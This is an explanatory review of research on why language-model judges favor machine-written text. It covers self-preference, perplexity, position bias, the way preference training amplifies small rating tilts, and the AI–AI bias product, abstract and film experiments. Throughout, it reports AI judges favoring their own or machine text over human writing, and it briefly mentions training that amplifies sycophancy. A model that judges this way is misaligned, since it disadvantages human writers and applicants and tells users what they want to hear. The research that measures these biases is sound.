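# Why language models favor machine-written text: perplexity, familiarity and learned style

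## The preference to be explained and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, judge text as well as write it. Companies and researchers use them to grade essays, screen job applications and decide which of two chatbots gave the better answer. When language models choose between human-written and machine-written texts, they often pick the machine-written ones, and more often than human readers do. This happens even when the text came from another company's model.

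Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product to recommend. When OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models picked it 89% of the time, while human readers who did not know the source picked it 36% of the time. This gap needs explaining because, if people had chosen the machine version as often as the models did, the simplest conclusion would be that it was the better description.

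In this literature, the judge is the model that scores texts or chooses between them, and a text's generator is the model that wrote it.

### Three preferences

The product experiment paired each of five generators with the same five models as judges, so in twenty of the twenty-five pairings the judge was reading another model's text. The result therefore can't be summed up as models preferring their own writing. It has at least three possible explanations.

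Self-preference is the extra favor a judge gives its own output, beyond what the text's quality and the judge's general leniency explain. Same-family preference is extra favor for text by other models from the judge's line or vendor, as when one of Meta's Llama models favors another's text. Shared preference for model text is a tendency to choose machine-written over human-written text more often than human judges do, whichever model wrote it.

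Published work often uses one term for different preferences. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers rated human and machine stories about equally, while the model judge favored the machine stories. The paper calls this "self-preference", but favoring machine stories over human ones does not by itself show that the judge favors its own model's stories over another model's. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) defines the term as a judge favoring its own résumés over those written by humans or other models, so the term covers two comparisons. *Play Favorites* (2025), by contrast, estimates self-bias and family-bias separately.

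The distinction matters because a judge can have one preference without the other. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes data from Laurito and colleagues, controlling for how attractive each generator's text was to all judges and how much each judge favored machine text in general. Judges' remaining preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The analysis would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. So these judges had a strong shared preference and no detectable self-preference.

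The reverse combination, self-preference without a shared preference for machine-written text, is also possible. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked a set of machine-written medical answers, and each judge placed its own answer on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The set included no human answers, so the result would hold even if every judge ranked a doctor's answer above all of them. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found no shared preference when thirteen models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Without author labels, the models picked GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for human readers. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so together they make the combination plausible but do not demonstrate it in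 any one judge.

Żatuchin points out that this matters in practice. Polishing a text with one model helps the writer with every model judge if the preference is shared, but hurts with the others if each model favors its own prose.

### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

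Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, they run it on an enormous collection of text, mostly written by people, and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with a list of more questions, because some documents continue that way. In fine-tuning, developers keep the same objective but use a much smaller collection of requests paired with good answers.

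Preference training comes next, and here the objective changes. People, or other models, look at several answers to the same request and rank them. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual recipe turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded rankings. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it gives chat models their assistant style, which is structured, explicit, polished and often long.

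A model judges whether answer A or answer B is better the same way it writes, by producing one token at a time. Its preferences could therefore come from the human text used in pretraining, the example answers, the rankings, or some mixture of these. Haverals and Martin describe current models as "preference-trained evaluators", which emphasizes the last stage, training on rankings. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, focus instead on an effect they attribute to both pretraining and alignment, which is that the training text becomes more predictable to the model.

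### Perplexity and likelihood

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. To compute it, one feeds the text to the model and notes the probability the model gave to each token just before that token appeared. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token))

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the four tokens of an invented text, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. Their average is −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. If another model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the average logarithm is −2.30 and the perplexity is 10. Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options, so the second model's result is equivalent to choosing at random among ten tokens at each step.

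Many papers instead report likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the text, usually as the average log probability per token. A higher average means lower perplexity, and either can be calculated from the other. Averaging over tokens keeps long texts from looking improbable merely because they are long.

The four-token example gave two perplexities for one text because perplexity depends on both the text and the model. The same product description may be highly predictable to one judge and quite unexpected to another. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this difference gets, using judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each judge's average log-probability per token was computed over the first 400 characters of each answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families,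 which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. No judge scored its own output, so the lower perplexity extends to text from other models in the judge's family.

Low perplexity does not mean good writing. If a sentence is repeated five times in a row, the fifth copy is almost perfectly predictable. Measuring a judge's perplexity also requires its own token probabilities, which vendors of closed models do not always provide. Wataoka and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 out of their perplexity analysis for this reason, although GPT-4 had shown the strongest self-preference of the eight models they tested.

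### How researchers test a judge

In a paired choice, the judge gets two texts and picks the better one. Researchers normally present each pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the verdicts. Some record only the choice. Wataoka and colleagues took the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to one, which also records how close the choice was. For example, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B became a score of 0.75 for A.

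A judge can also score a document on its own, without comparing it to another. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing of one document at a time from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, with no explanation. On four documents by Popov, all 10,944 marks fell between 2.5 and 6.8, and three values made up 76% of the marks from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. With marks this coarse, a small average preference mostly means that the judge gave the next higher common value slightly more often.

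With single scores, a judge may also give its own text high marks because it gives everything high marks, or because the text is good and every judge rates it highly. This is why the definition of self-preference includes the word "extra". In a second study, on 90 machine-written texts, Popov estimated both tendencies from the other combinations of judge and generator, and used them to predict the mark each judge would give its own family. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored its family 0.34 points above the prediction and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 above, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family 0.28 below, so evidently not every judge has a self-preference.

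The newest format breaks quality into yes/no criteria, and the judge decides on each. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to write without commas. They counted how often a judge passed a text on a criterion that the text had failed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own failures by the rate for failures of unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of the others', the ratio is 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of both is inaccurate, but its ratio is 1, so it has no self-preference. To measure same-family preference, they computed a second ratio, using the failures of other models from the judge's family instead of the judge's own.

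Most writing has no such checker, so human verdicts have to serve as the reference. But if a judge rates its own model's answers higher than people do, the cause may be self-preference or a preference for those answers that all models share. To separate the two, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, takes the judge's excess preference over the human labels and subtracts the same excess measured in six unrelated control judges.

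### Position bias

Judges also respond to a text's position in the prompt. This position bias can be very large in paired choices. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of news article summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs in the most consistent case and 53% in the least consistent.

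The favored position differs between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order of the texts. The model chose the second text in both orders in 794 of these cases, and the first in one. The favored position also depends on the prompt's layout. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favored the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could shift a judge's preference from the first summary to the second.

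Awuni and colleagues argue that inconsistency alone cannot explain all of these reversals. Suppose a judge ignores position and picks the text it prefers with probability p each time, independently. It reverses itself when it picks that text in one order but not the other, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), at most one half. Their Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, a rate that fits a judge that picks the first text about 88% of the time regardless of content.

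Presenting every pair in both orders stops position from favoring either side. It does not restore the preference that position has hidden. A judge that always takes the first text will pick the machine's version in one order and the human's in the other, and will score exactly 50% however the texts differ. For a judge that follows position on a share f of pairs and picks the machine's text on a share p of the rest, the measured result is

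measured share = 0.5 × f + p × (1 − f)

Laurito and colleagues work through a case in which order decides the verdict on 80% of items (f) and the true preference is 90% (p). The measured share is 58%, so a strong preference looks weak. In the 27 runs of their experiment for which Żatuchin could recover the positions, order decided the verdict on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. At that median, a true preference of 80% would be measured as 68%.

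A model's bias toward one position in a pair can be stronger for some texts than for others, which can distort comparisons between them. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the pairs that included its own product descriptions, but in only 26% of the pairs with other models' descriptions. In the raw figures, it seemed to disfavor its own text by almost 20 points. Żatuchin found a 2-point difference in favor of its own text among the items where it gave the same verdict in both orders.

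Keeping only the consistent verdicts does not fully solve the problem, however. When Awuni and colleagues did so, their estimate of same-family preference rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. They do not call the higher figure a correction, because the remaining pairs are a selected set and come disproportionately from the more consistent judges. Letting the judge declare a tie helps somewhat. In tests by Zarei and colleagues, allowing ties and having the judge first reflect on each criterion together cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

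Order can also affect judgments in the other formats. Yes/no criteria remove the problem of which answer comes first, as Pombal and colleagues note, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for a single text shift with the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and, when there are several criteria, with the order of those criteria.

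## The proposed explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these preferences. A judge may take predictable text for good text, recognize and favor its own writing, judge by a style it learned in training, or have picked up the biases of a reward model. Two rival explanations are that the machine's text may be better or may agree with what the judge already believes, neither of which requires a bias toward machine writing as such. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

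### Low perplexity

Training makes a model better at predicting text like its training data. The perplexity explanation adds that a model acting as a judge rates text higher because it is predictable, even when asked only about quality. A model's own output is usually predictable to it, because it wrote that output by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability. Self-preference would then be a special case of a preference for familiar text, and it should disappear when the judge compares its own text with someone else's text of equal perplexity.

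Wataoka and colleagues proposed this explanation and supported it by comparing how strongly model and human verdicts vary with perplexity. They suggest that high-perplexity text may come from subjects the judge does not fully understand. They acknowledge that GPT-4 seems to contradict this, since it has good knowledge of many subjects and still had the strongest self-preference. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that a language model can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may choose between comparable answers by how well each follows the model's own policies, which is closer to the learned-style explanation below.

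People like familiar text too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper also reports this tendency in training data. In 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. So perplexity can explain a gap between model and human judges only if models give predictability more weight than people do.

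### Self-recognition

According to the self-recognition explanation, a model rates its own text higher because it recognizes the text as its own from traces such as words and constructions it uses often. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* after finding that models with better self-recognition also had a stronger self-preference. They use "self" only to mean that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text, and don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. By their definitions, a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it.

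A correlation between recognition and preference does not show which causes the other. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that models tend to claim authorship of text they consider better. In that case, the preference causes the apparent recognition. Perplexity could also cause both, if a judge finds its own text familiar and treats familiarity as a sign of quality and authorship.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) predicts that if recognition depends on small details of wording, changing those details will reduce self-preference, even when the content stays the same. The perplexity explanation also predicts a reduction, because the changes probably make the text less predictable to the model that wrote it. An experimenter would have to measure perplexity before and after the changes to tell the two explanations apart.

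Self-recognition does not explain why a judge favors text from another vendor's model over text written by a person. Judges might recognize and favor machine writing in general, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

### Learned style

The learned-style explanation attributes the preference to post-training, which teaches a model to write in an assistant style and also changes what it treats as a good answer. As a judge, the model then gives higher scores to text in that style. Because other vendors train their models toward similar styles, and most people do not write that way, this explanation predicts that the judge will favor machine text whichever company's model wrote it.

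*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these training methods, describes preference training as largely a matter of style. The book shows how two versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, answered a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of prose. After preference training, the model wrote a numbered list with bold headings, followed by separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert notes that the two answers contain similar information.

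This explanation most naturally predicts a preference shared across models. It predicts self-preference or same-family preference only to the extent that assistant style differs between vendors, making the judge's own variety the closest to what it learned.

### Reward models

The reward-model explanation puts the cause one step earlier, in the reward model, which can learn to favor any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives confidence as an example. If confident answers are also more often correct, the reward model learns to score confident-sounding answers higher. Training then pushes the language model toward that feature, and the language model may also favor it when judging text.

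The reward-model explanation overlaps heavily with learned style, but the two predict the bias in different places. If reward models are the source, they should favor assistant-like prose when researchers use them directly to score texts, and a language model that learned only from example answers should not have the preference. Under the learned-style explanation, such a model could have it, because example answers also teach a style. Developers often take their example answers from another model that has already gone through preference training, so a clean comparison is hard to find.

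### Two rival accounts

The simplest alternative explanation is that the machine-written text is better. Żatuchin cites work by Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on tasks with checkable answers, those answers were usually correct. The definition of self-preference used here excludes such cases.

Shared preference is harder to explain this way because the comparison is with human judges, so the models would have to be responding to some merit that people miss. That is plausible for a medical answer that a lay reader can't check, but less so for the product descriptions in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, because product descriptions are meant to appeal to buyers.

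The other rival explanation is that the judge favors text that agrees with what it already believes. Żatuchin's example is a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which a model answered questions using one passage from a search and one written by a language model. The models relied more on passages they had written themselves, by 14.8 percentage points after allowing for differences between writers and between readers. But a model that writes a passage to answer a question puts its own belief into it, so, as Żatuchin points out, the experiment can't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for text it agrees with.

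Agreement could also explain same-family preference, since models from one family train on similar data and probably share many beliefs. In Tan and colleagues' data, models relied more on passages by other members of their family than on those by outsiders. Agreement is a weaker explanation when both texts report the same facts, as in the product experiment.

### How a small tilt in the rankings grows

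The learned-style and reward-model explanations both assume that training turns a mild human preference into a strong tendency in the model. The mathematics of preference training shows how this can happen.

Suppose two answers to a request are equally good, but one has a certain feature, such as a bulleted list, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. The reward model fits

0.6 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

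where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the answers with and without the list. Solving for the difference gives ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the list is worth 0.405 points of reward.

The standard objective for training the language model on these scores is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the probabilities of the model in training, and π_ref is those of the reference, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the reference. According to Lambert, most implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

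This objective has an exact solution. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y that the model writes, so the whole objective is the average of

r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Apart from a constant, this equals −β times the divergence between π and a reweighted reference, in which each answer's probability has gained a factor of exp(r(y)/β). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model therefore has the probabilities

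π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing this formula for answer a by the same formula for answer b removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.405 points multiplies the odds by exp(4.05), or about 58. This is the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 raised to the tenth power. If the reference model used lists in 10% of its answers, the trained model would use them in about 86%.

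Real preference data contain tilts of this size. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a data set used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used a lot of jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The answers also differed in other ways, so these percentages do not measure the effect of structure or jargon alone.

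Even a smaller bias matters if raters share it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a hypothetical case where working conditions shift the choices of 20% of raters by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall result from 50% to 53%. Collecting more rankings averages out random errors but doesn't remove a shift in one direction.

| How often the feature wins | Reward it earns | Increase in odds at β = 0.1 | Use after training, if 10% before |
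|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (hypothetical shift) | 0.12 | 3.3-fold | 27% |
| 54.4% (jargon) | 0.18 | 5.8-fold | 39% |
| 60% (worked example) | 0.405 | 58-fold | 86% |
| 65.5% (structure) | 0.64 | about 610-fold | 99% |

The 60% tilt would raise the odds only 1.5-fold at β = 1, but more than 3,000-fold at β = 0.05. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a different objective, under which the model's probabilities would be proportional to exp(r). A model choosing between the two answers in the worked example would then produce the list 60% of the time, as often as raters chose it. The growth in the table therefore comes from the training objective, not from the raters.

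### What the calculation leaves out

The 58-fold figure assumes that answers with and without the feature are otherwise alike. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general condition. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any feature. The feature's odds change by a factor equal to the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers that have the feature, divided by the same average over those that don't. If lists often come with padding that raters dislike, the factor shrinks and can fall below one. When β is small, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average and reverse the direction of the change.

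A feature can also win most comparisons and still become rarer. When β is large, whether training makes a feature more or less common depends on the average difference in reward. Suppose a feature wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it is a bulleted list and the tenth prompt asks for a letter of condolence. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward difference is −0.09, so training would make it rarer.

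Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward differences predict if agreement with the user rises or falls. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers earned more reward on average, and less often on the other prompts.

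Actual training does not reach the ideal solution, because reward models learn from a limited number of rankings and developers train for a limited time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the error caused by such limits from the error that would remain if training worked perfectly. It does not show that the ideal model's text would be less varied than human writing, since that depends on the reward, the reference model and the human text used for comparison.

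In other cases the calculation may understate the change. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains the language model on the rankings without a separate reward model. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), β does not reliably keep a DPO-trained model close to its reference, because the method can imply infinite rewards. If each pair appears only once in the data, the winner has won 100% of its comparisons, which no finite lead in score can fit exactly.

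The 58-fold figure is therefore best read as showing that a small tilt can grow very large, not as an estimate for any particular chatbot.

### Why likelihood already contains the learned reward

The same formula shows why it is hard to separate low perplexity from learned style. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Z is the same for any two answers to the same request, so the difference in their log likelihood under the trained model is the difference under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β. An answer can be likely because it was already predictable before preference training, or because it has features that this training rewarded.

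Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, use the equation in the other direction. Rearranged, it recovers the reward from the two models' likelihoods:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

This is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model".

A judge that ignored predictability and always chose the answer with the higher learned reward would still tend to choose answers with low perplexity, as measured by the judge's own probabilities. Both explanations therefore predict a correlation between low perplexity and favorable verdicts.

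The reward's effect on perplexity depends on the size of the reward and the length of the text. A feature worth 0.405 points adds 4.05 to the log likelihood of a whole answer, which lowers perplexity by only about 4% if the answer is 100 tokens long. At the same length, a total lead of three points, enough to win 95% of comparisons, would add 0.3 per token and lower perplexity by about 26%. Awuni and colleagues measured a larger difference, 0.69 per token, between answers from a judge's own model family and answers from other families.

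A researcher with access to both the reference model and the trained model could measure the two parts separately. It would point to familiarity if verdicts correlate with likelihood under the reference model, and to learned reward if they correlate with the change in likelihood between the two models.

Even this would not separate the explanations completely, because raters themselves seem to like predictable text. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus α times its log likelihood under the reference model. Putting this into the formula gives

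π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness/β)

With illustrative values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5. An answer that was twice as likely as an equally useful one before training would then be 2.8 times as likely afterward. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, but they used average likelihood per token, so these values can't go directly into a formula about whole answers. If the tendency is real, preference training partly rewards predictability itself.

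### Why writing in a style does not entail preferring it

The formulas above give the probability that a model writes a particular answer to a user's request. A judge receives a different prompt, containing the request, two answers and an instruction to compare them, and it may need to produce only the letter A or B. The formula for π* does not determine the probability of that letter. Panickssery and colleagues also note that the generator and the judge share an underlying model but receive different prompts and can behave differently.

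Researchers can get a preference-trained model's evaluation of an answer by calculating the reward implied by its likelihoods, as Rafailov and colleagues do, or by prompting the model to judge the answer. The two results may differ. Three of the eight judges tested by Wataoka and colleagues slightly undervalued their own answers compared with human raters, even though they assigned those answers lower perplexity than other models' answers. All three were small early models and may have been poor judges in general, so this is only weak evidence about current models.

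There are still good reasons to expect some carryover from writing to judging. A model uses the same weights for both, and training on one task often affects another. When a prompt asks which answer is more helpful, the model also relies on what it has learned about helpfulness, much of it from post-training. But the amount of carryover has to be measured by experiment. The most direct experiment would train a model to write in a different style, with no examples of judging, and check whether its verdicts change too.

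### What to expect in each case

The table below gives the simplest version of each prediction. "Sibling" means another model from the judge's family, and "gains" means the judge rates the rewritten text higher than the original.

| Explanation | Own text | Sibling's text | Other vendors' text against human text | Predictable human text | Human text rewritten by a model | Changed authorship label |
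|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | Favored, usually most of all | Favored, usually less than own | Favored if more predictable to the judge | Favored | Gains if it becomes more predictable | No effect |
| Self-recognition | Favored if recognized | Favored only if mistaken for own | Not favored | Not favored | Gains only if the judge takes it for its own | Favor follows the label |
| Learned style | Favored | Favored about as much, if training was similar | Favored if in assistant style | Not favored for being predictable | Gains if moved toward assistant style | No effect |
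| Reward models | Favored | Favored if trained with a similar reward model | Favored if vendors' reward models share a bias | Not favored for being predictable | Gains if it acquires rewarded features | No effect |
| Better text | Favored only as quality warrants | Favored only as quality warrants | Favored, also by well-informed people | Favored only as quality warrants | Gains if the rewrite improves it | No effect |
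| Agreement with beliefs | Favored if it states the judge's beliefs | Favored where beliefs are shared | Favored if the human text contradicts beliefs that models share | Favored if it agrees | No effect if the content is the same | No effect |

Predictable human text is the clearest way to distinguish the perplexity explanation from the style explanation. A routine legal notice, for example, may be highly predictable without reading like a chatbot's answer. If judges favor such texts as much as equally predictable machine texts, the preference is probably due to familiarity rather than style.

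Rewriting a text can change its wording while keeping its facts, so it is a good way to test whether a model favors text that agrees with its beliefs. It is less useful for separating the other explanations, because a model's rewrite usually makes a text both more predictable and closer to assistant style, and may also make it clearer.

Changing the label tests only part of the self-recognition explanation. If a judge gives a text higher marks when the prompt names the judge as the author, it favors text it takes for its own, but this doesn't show that it can identify its own text without a label. A judge may also respond to a name for reasons unrelated to itself, such as the reputation of a company or of human writers. Popov therefore used the names of rival models and people as well as the judge's own family, and predicted in advance that texts labeled with a model's name would score lower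 than texts labeled with a human name.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had judges evaluate models' selections rather than their prose, so there was no writing style to favor. The paper argues that if the perplexity explanation is right, a judge should still favor its own selections, because they follow its own pattern of choice and should be familiar to it. The judges showed no significant self-preference after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the judges' severity. This counts against the perplexity explanation only if a model's own selections have lower perplexity for it.

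None of the columns separates the learned-style explanation from the reward-model explanation, because both predict that judges will favor text with the features that training rewarded. To tell them apart, researchers have to score human and machine texts with the reward models themselves, and compare versions of a judge from before and after each stage of post-training.

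## Choices between human-written and machine-written text across vendors

The best-known evidence of a shared preference for model text comes from three experiments that Laurito and colleagues published in July 2025. The human texts were sellers' descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films. Five models each wrote competing versions, and the same five then chose between the human text and each machine text, with each pair shown in both orders. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. All date from 2023 or 2024, so the results describe models several generations old.

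### Products, abstracts and films

The generators got different kinds of information in the three experiments. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features, leaving out the promotional language, and the generator worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the generator got the full text without the abstract, plus a target length, because without one the machine abstracts ran two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it got only the title and the year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the plot in training. The first two experiments therefore compare two accounts of the same facts, while the film experiment also compares a model's recall with what Wikipedia's editors wrote.

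The prompts asked the judge to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review or suggest a film to buy, as a user might ask an assistant to do. None asked which text was better written. The judge answered in its own words, and a second query extracted the choice. Laurito and colleagues dropped answers without a clear choice and allowed up to about 30% of answers to be dropped. Most judges rarely failed to choose, but GPT-3.5 failed in 108 to 142 of the 500 film comparisons for each generator.

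Averaged over all 25 pairings of generator and judge, the models chose the machine version 78% of the time for products, 61% for abstracts and 63% for films. Depending on the judge, they chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. Both generators come from OpenAI, so the five judges can't have been responding to machine authorship alone, and all of them favored something particular to GPT-4's descriptions.

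### The human comparison

Human readers judged only the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine version.

| Item | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

For products, people and models disagreed about which version was better. For abstracts and films, both preferred GPT-4's version, but the models did so more often. There was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The size of the shared preference evidently depends a good deal on the kind of text and on which model generated it.

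Laurito and colleagues call their human test preliminary. They recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, and six of them judged each set of items. The assistants did not know which texts were machine-written, and they could say that they had no preference, an answer that counted as invalid when a model gave it. With six readers, one or two people with unusual taste could account for much of the 12-point gap on GPT-4's film summaries, but they could hardly account for the 53-point gap on products.

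### Halo effect, hidden markers or better prose

Laurito and colleagues interpret the gap as a kind of halo effect. The judge is choosing between two descriptions of the same product. If it picks one because of the prose, it either treats style as evidence about the product or favors that sort of text. It can do either without identifying the text as machine-written.

Good prose might still be a fair signal, for example of a careful seller. The paper therefore treats human choices as an upper limit on how much legitimate information the prose carries, on the grounds that such information should sway people too. This is the most disputable step in the argument, because a model may detect a detail that a person skims over, especially in an abstract from an unfamiliar field.

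Laurito and colleagues also leave open the possibility that judges choose machine text because they penalize signs of the writer's race, class, gender or nationality, which human writing sometimes carries and machine prose mostly lacks. They cite earlier research in which language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. They think the preference probably combines this effect with a separate response to the difference between human and machine prose, but their data can't separate the two. Comparing human texts with and without these signs could test the idea. If the penalty explained most of the preference, judges should be close to neutral between machine texts and human texts without the signs.

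General trust in machines seems a weaker explanation. The judges saw no author labels, and *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that, of six newer models questioned in January 2026, only GPT-5 stated significantly more trust in algorithms than in human experts.

Two months after the experiments appeared, the same journal published a critical letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). Yu objected to comparing the models' preference to discrimination against a social group. Because the authorship was never stated, Yu argued, the models may be reacting to superficial regularities of style. Yu also suspected that some of the human texts, especially amateur ones, were less polished, and proposed adding expert-written texts. If developers train models to communicate effectively,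 Yu added, a preference for such communication might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that two of the three sets of human texts, the product descriptions and the abstracts, were typically written by experts. Online sellers often hire professionals to write descriptions, and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They also responded to the efficiency argument, saying that "effective" has to mean effective for someone. If the readers are people, the models' choices are out of step with the human raters' preferences. Machine text is more effective if the readers are other models, but that is the outcome the paper warns about.

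The two sides disagree less about the cause than their exchange suggests. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the result can be described as models reacting to stylistic regularities, with a halo effect on the product. They defend "identity" mainly as a useful frame for the experiment's design and consequences, and they agree that more work is needed to separate the possible causes. Their answer on quality relies on the small group of human raters, so a larger human study would help settle that dispute.

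### Testing for an own-model term

The average results could hide some self-preference. If each model favored its own text strongly and other models' text mildly, the overall preference for machine text would still be high. Because the generators and judges are the same five models, the design can separate the two. Żatuchin rebuilt the three five-by-five tables of results from the public counts, 21,828 valid choices in all, and fitted this model to each table:

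share choosing machine text = average + generator effect + judge effect + own-model term + noise

The generator effect is how attractive one model's texts are across all judges. The judge effect is how much one judge favors machine text, regardless of which model wrote it. The own-model term applies only to the five cells in which a model judges its own text.

The estimate of the own-model term is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. Each generator and each judge appears once in the first group and four times in the second, so their effects have equal weight in both averages and cancel in the subtraction. For products, the judges chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, which gives +1.3 points.

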